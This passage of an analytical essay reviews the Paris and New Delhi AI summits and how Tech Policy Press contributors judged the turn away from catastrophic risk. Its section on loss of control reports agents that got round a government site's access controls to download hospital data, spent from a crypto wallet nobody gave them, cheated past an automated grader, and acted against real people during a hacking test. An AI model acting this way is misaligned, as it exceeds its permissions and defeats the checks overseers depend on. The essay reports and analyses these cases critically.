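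Companies also made different promises from those at Seoul, where companies had promised to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe enough. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* reports that they promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve their testing across languages.

More governments signed the New Delhi Declaration than signed the Paris text. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations when the summit ended. The embassy's list has 89, of which 87 are countries, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The United States and Britain signed this time, along with China and Russia. Brookings took the American signature as a sign that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal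 global governance. The wording fits that view. The Paris text referred to human rights, gender equality and a UN dialogue on AI governance, and the New Delhi text mentions none of them.

Tech Policy Press covered the India summit far more closely than Bletchley or Seoul, publishing at least four articles between 13 and 18 February. Amber Sinha, a contributing editor, argued that the shift he had seen at Paris "has reached its logical conclusion". In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026), he called the Paris and India summits trade events meant mainly to attract private investment. India expected more than $200 billion in investment over the next two years.

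Gupta (2026) examined the programme in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*. Government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the 793 public events, and multinational companies and industry associations ran another 35 per cent. Words such as "innovation" and "growth" filled the agenda, while "human rights" and "discrimination" were mostly missing from the titles of the main sessions. Gupta called this keyword analysis rough and gave no word counts. Sinha also relied on an analysis by the Internet Freedom Foundation, which Gupta founded, so the two essays are not fully independent evidence.

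The publication's news report gave more space to people who welcomed the change. In Bansal (2026), *What Is at Stake as Global Leaders Gather for India's AI Summit*, Dhruv Garg of the Indian Governance and Policy Project described "a more mature phase" in which governments had moved on from setting up guardrails to putting AI to use. His organisation had held events before the summit and planned a panel at it. Astha Kapoor, of the think tank Aapti Institute, instead said that each host chooses a theme to suit its own needs and the geopolitics of the moment. Her explanation fits the French case better than Garg's. If governments had moved on because the earlier work was done, the risk thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul should have appeared in a later declaration, but neither the Paris declaration nor the New Delhi one includes them.

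## Was the change a loss? How its contributors disagreed

Tech Policy Press contributors mostly accepted that the Paris summit had turned away from catastrophic risk, but they judged this very differently. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed it. Others thought the argument over safety and innovation missed the real issue, which some saw as the power of large technology companies and others as how little power the people affected by AI have.

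### MacCarthy's case for the change

Two weeks after the summit opened, MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, wrote that its lasting result was a chance to "marginalize the so-called existential risks of AI". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and a one-sentence statement warned of human extinction. Policymakers were embarrassed to endorse the fear and afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted the "malleable" term "AI safety".
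2. The term has nevertheless "always connoted" stopping AI from escaping human control and threatening humanity's existence.
3. That danger is speculative and distracts from real ones, such as AI that helps non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, spreads disinformation or enables new cyberattacks.
4. The Paris summit largely ignored the speculative danger, so governments can now concentrate on testing models for the real ones.

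MacCarthy wanted government testing bodies to keep companies working on foreseeable risks, including algorithmic bias, so he was not asking for less oversight. He regretted that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, because their signatures would have confirmed that existential risk had become a lower priority.

The second step is hard to reconcile with the first. If politicians could use "AI safety" to talk about cyberattacks and disinformation, the term did not always refer to extinction risk. The British government had also used it at Bletchley to cover bias. MacCarthy may be right about what the word suggested to many people, but that is a reason to rename the subject rather than drop it.

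The third step needs evidence that concern about extinction displaced other work, but MacCarthy's own example suggests the opposite. Britain and the United States set up their safety institutes in late 2023, when talk of extinction was prominent. A year later they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and MacCarthy praised this as work on real risks. The problem with the fourth step is that the Paris statement leaves out chemical and biological weapons as well as loss of control, so the governments dropped one of the dangers he most wanted them to address.

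### Russell and Tegmark

MacCarthy quoted two critics of the summit, taking both quotations from the Financial Times. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said, "You cannot have innovation without safety." Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley, and MacCarthy used the word in his title.

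Russell's sentence is too sweeping, since engineers have often built a technology first and made it safe later. His other remarks make a better argument. Before the summit he told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard, that AI systems must come with "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm. He called the leaked draft of the Paris statement "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. A year later in New Delhi, he accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026).

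These remarks seem to rest on the view that a company that exposes everyone to a risk should have to show that the risk is small. MacCarthy did not answer that. Calling a danger speculative means that little is known about it, and an unknown probability is not necessarily low. But Russell's demand also has a drawback, because no developer can guarantee against every disaster that someone can imagine. A regulator therefore needs some evidence that a danger is real before acting on it.

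### What became of the two institutes

Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute ten days before MacCarthy's essay appeared. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work "won't change". The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now criticised the partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to military and national security uses of AI.

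MacCarthy wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the new name meant less attention to bias, but the announcement he quoted had already settled this by stating that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said his department dealt with bias through other programmes.

Britain also continued to address the danger that MacCarthy hoped to marginalise. On the day his essay appeared, the government told both houses that risks might come not only from people misusing AI but "from the models themselves". The statement, published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the institute as critical to dealing with these risks. The institute has since prioritised research on whether people can still monitor what AI agents do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved", meaning that developers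 cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

MacCarthy told readers to watch whether the American institute would survive the Trump administration's review. It survived with a new name and different duties. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued that June, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would test models under voluntary agreements and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". MacCarthy's list was similar but included disinformation. CAISI was also to compare American AI with that of rival countries and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which are odd tasks for a neutral tester.

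By November 2026 the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), adds that staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. MacCarthy had valued the institutes for their "informative joint assessments" of new models. The American institute took up most of the risks he wanted it to study, but the public can no longer learn much from its findings.

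### Is loss of control still "far-fetched"?

MacCarthy called the risks that the summit ignored "far-fetched". Evidence relevant to that judgement came in 2026, when OpenAI set up a public list of cases in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps largely by themselves) had misbehaved. It did so after a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the list had reached 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also warned more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September.

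In one case that OpenAI marked "critical", an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. When the site blocked its request, the model got around the access controls. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning. A second AI model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another case, which OpenAI found out about in September, a model paid for something on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

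The British institute also had an incident, during a test of hacking ability. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents with internet access went beyond their task and took "sustained action against real people". The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

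These cases undermine MacCarthy's division between real cyber risks and speculative control risks, because an agent that breaks into a government website poses both kinds of risk. People have already lost control of individual agents for hours or days, so "far-fetched" is no longer a fair description of that risk.

To cause human extinction, however, an AI system would need aims that conflict with human survival and enough ability to defeat everyone who tried to stop it. The agents in the hospital and wallet cases were trying to finish tasks that people had set, and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. Turning the count of 19 into a rate would also require the number of times the agents ran without incident.

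Forlini quotes a mundane explanation from Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley. If the program that scores a model during training doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the model cheats more. Developers can in principle correct this fault, but only if they notice it, and in the hospital case the automated grader detected the cheating inconsistently.

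Others see the same behaviour as a warning of something larger. Writing about similar cases at OpenAI, the blog thezvi called them "early forms of instrumental convergence", the theory that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire access and resources, because these help with nearly everything. The cases fit the theory's first step, since the agents took access that no one had given them. But getting round a login to finish a task does not show that a model would resist being switched off, which the theory also requires. The 2026 evidence makes one part of the argument for existential risk more believable and leaves the rest about as believable as before.

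### The power of large technology companies

In January 2025, two weeks before the summit, Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, and Michelle Nie, a fellow there, argued in *The Paris AI Action Summit* that the hosts risked ignoring "the elephant in the room". The institute campaigns against monopolies, and the two argued that a few companies control what everyone else needs to build and use AI and also help governments write the rules. They said a summit that ignored this could not deliver the "public interest" AI that France had promised.

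For the first premise, they noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold two-thirds of the market for cloud computing, the rented computing power on which developers train and run models. They added that Nvidia has a monopoly on designing advanced AI chips and TSMC on making them, and that the big companies also control most of the phones, browsers and search engines through which people reach AI. For the second premise, they pointed to corporate involvement in the working groups for the EU AI Act's code of practice and in advice on national AI strategies, including France's.

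The evidence on cloud computing and chips is strong. The claim that large technology companies have "actual or de facto control" over OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Mistral is weaker. Google owns DeepMind, but the other three are separate companies that rely on bigger ones for money or computing power, and a dependent company can still make its own decisions. The second premise also needs more support. Companies on an advisory group have access, but proving capture would require showing that this access changed the rules.

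William Burns, a fellow at Tech Policy Press, took the argument further three days before the summit. In *The Paris AI Action Summit* (Burns, 2025), he compared AI summits to climate conferences, which he thought had become lobbying opportunities for the fossil fuel industry. He cited a Transnational Institute report that found the UN had spent 20 years bringing corporations into global governance, to the exclusion of civil society and poorer countries. This approach is officially called "multistakeholderism", the idea that everyone with an interest in a decision should take part in making it.

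Burns objected mainly to a line on the summit's website that said citizens, start-ups and major corporations all faced "the same question". He replied that their interests "are not aligned and probably cannot be aligned". He has a good case on jobs, prices and data, where a company may gain at the expense of its workers or users. But the claim fails for extinction, which would be as bad for a shareholder as for anyone else. Burns did not discuss that risk, so his argument can show that companies should have had a smaller part in Bletchley, but not that the summit was wrong to take up extinction.

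He offered a test that the summit could pass, which was whether its organisers would keep their promise to help carry out the Global Digital Compact. This UN agreement of September 2024 includes a commitment to connect the remaining 2.6 billion people to the internet. But he expected the big technology firms to leave Paris "yet more powerful than before".

### People without decision-making power

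Nearly 300 academics, campaigners and other specialists met at Sciences Po, a Paris university, just before the summit for the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium. Tech Policy Press published a series of essays by participants. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) wrote that AI arrives in most people's lives "from the top down" and asked what it would mean to build it from the bottom up.

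In *Civil Society* (2025), Constance Bommelaer de Leusse and Pierre Noro try to explain why governments fail to protect the public themselves. They describe AI governance as a "social dilemma", in which each party does what suits it best and all of them end up worse off. Suppose two countries would both prefer strict common rules to none. AI companies promise growth and cheaper public services to whichever country regulates less. A country that adopts strict rules alone loses investment to its neighbour, and a country whose neighbour has adopted them can gain by holding back, so neither adopts them.

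Their evidence is that leaders at Paris spoke mainly about their own industries, and that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The speeches fit the theory well, but the British refusal fits less well, because Britain had wanted more about national security in the text.

They propose a remedy from game theory, which is to bring in other players when the existing ones are stuck in a bad outcome. They want civil society to act as a "counterpower" that audits AI systems, takes part in policy and seeks redress for people whom AI has harmed. But a new player helps only by changing what the others stand to gain or lose. Two public consultations drew more than 11,000 contributions before the summit, but the essay doesn't identify any line of the Paris statement that changed as a result. It recommends common methods, alliances with regulators and secure funding as next steps. The alliances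 seem most useful, because regulators can impose penalties and campaigners can't.

The authors compare civil society to the Third Estate, the commoners' delegates of 1789, who represented at least 97 per cent of France but had one vote in three. The comparison is less encouraging than they suggest, because those delegates broke the deadlock by declaring themselves the National Assembly, and unelected campaign groups can hardly do the same.

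Blair Attard-Frost, whom Hendrix had interviewed on "AI countergovernance" a year earlier, put more trust in resistance. Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Countergovernance* that communities and workers have "little funding and no decision-making power". Their example of resistance is the response to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill the government introduced in 2022. Critics said it left terms such as "high-impact system" vague, gave its new regulator too little power and was shaped more by industry than by the public. Unions, researchers and advocacy groups sent open letters and briefs, proposed amendments and testified before a committee, where the bill stalled. It died in January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament, which ends all unfinished business.

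The authors drew three lessons from this. Opponents should build personal relationships and temporary coalitions, including with unions and with public servants who can speak up anonymously. They should work locally, where a workplace or a city can refuse a particular system. And communities should teach themselves how AI affects them rather than depend on official "AI literacy" campaigns.

The Canadian case is a mixed success. Two of the authors testified against the bill, so they know the campaign well but are not neutral judges of its effect, and they claim only that it "helped" to stall the bill. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued. That left Canada without a national law that people harmed by AI might have used, which suggests that countergovernance is better at blocking a bad rule than at producing a good one. Local refusal has a similar limit. A city can ban its own police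 from using facial recognition, but it can't stop someone elsewhere from using AI to carry out a cyberattack.

The symposium's participants disagreed on whether to work with official projects. Attard-Frost and colleagues warned that governments and industry often co-opt "participatory AI" and "public interest AI" for their own ends. In *Participatory AI*, Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025) instead asked how public voices could shape the Current AI fund. Davies and Tennison (2025) reported in *The Participatory Turn* that guests at a reception after the summit's first day heard that "the default path of AI is not democracy", a claim few of the other essayists would have disputed.

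### Common ground, and who defended Bletchley

None of these writers wanted governments to leave AI to the companies. MacCarthy wanted public bodies to test models, von Thun and Nie wanted regulators independent of industry, and the symposium's essayists wanted affected people to have power over decisions. They disagreed about whether voluntary cooperation with companies is good enough. MacCarthy was content with it. AI Now argued that concern about existential risk had tied governments more closely to the industry, because most of the work done in the name of safety was voluntary and led by companies. If that is right, the problem is the reliance on voluntary, company-led work rather than the concern about existential risk. The tests of weapons and cyber risks that MacCarthy preferred have the same problem, since the testers depend on the companies' consent.

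Several contributors also refused to choose between safety and innovation. At a dinner for leaders on the summit's first evening, the sociologist Alondra Nelson called that a "false choice". Her speech, *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025), gave the example of environmental standards that had led carmakers to develop the catalytic converter. A week later, in *Human Rights Can Be the Spark of AI Innovation*, anlen (2025) regretted that leaders had "downplayed" safety and listed inventions that grew out of struggles for rights, such as encrypted messaging and screen readers for blind people. Nelson's example supports the point better, because regulation drove the catalytic converter, whereas many of the inventions anlen listed met a need without any rule requiring them. MacCarthy's essay links to an article whose title suggests a similar view, *Paris Just Hosted a Major AI Summit. Its Biggest Debate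 Was a Trap* (21 February 2025).

Nelson had attended the Bletchley summit and anlen regretted the loss of safety as a theme, but both were defending rights and public trust. None of these contributors argued that governments should have kept extinction or loss of control at the centre of the summits, though other publications did. Transformer complained that Paris had ignored the risk thresholds promised at Seoul, and Wildeford made the case in more detail in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. He argued that summits exist to settle what no company or government can settle alone, which is close to Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro's dilemma. He thought the earlier summits had worked, because public pressure had led the biggest developers to publish safety frameworks. The French company Mistral had promised one at Seoul but not produced it, and hardly anyone at Paris seemed to mind. Unlike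 MacCarthy, Wildeford was glad that the United States and Britain had not signed.
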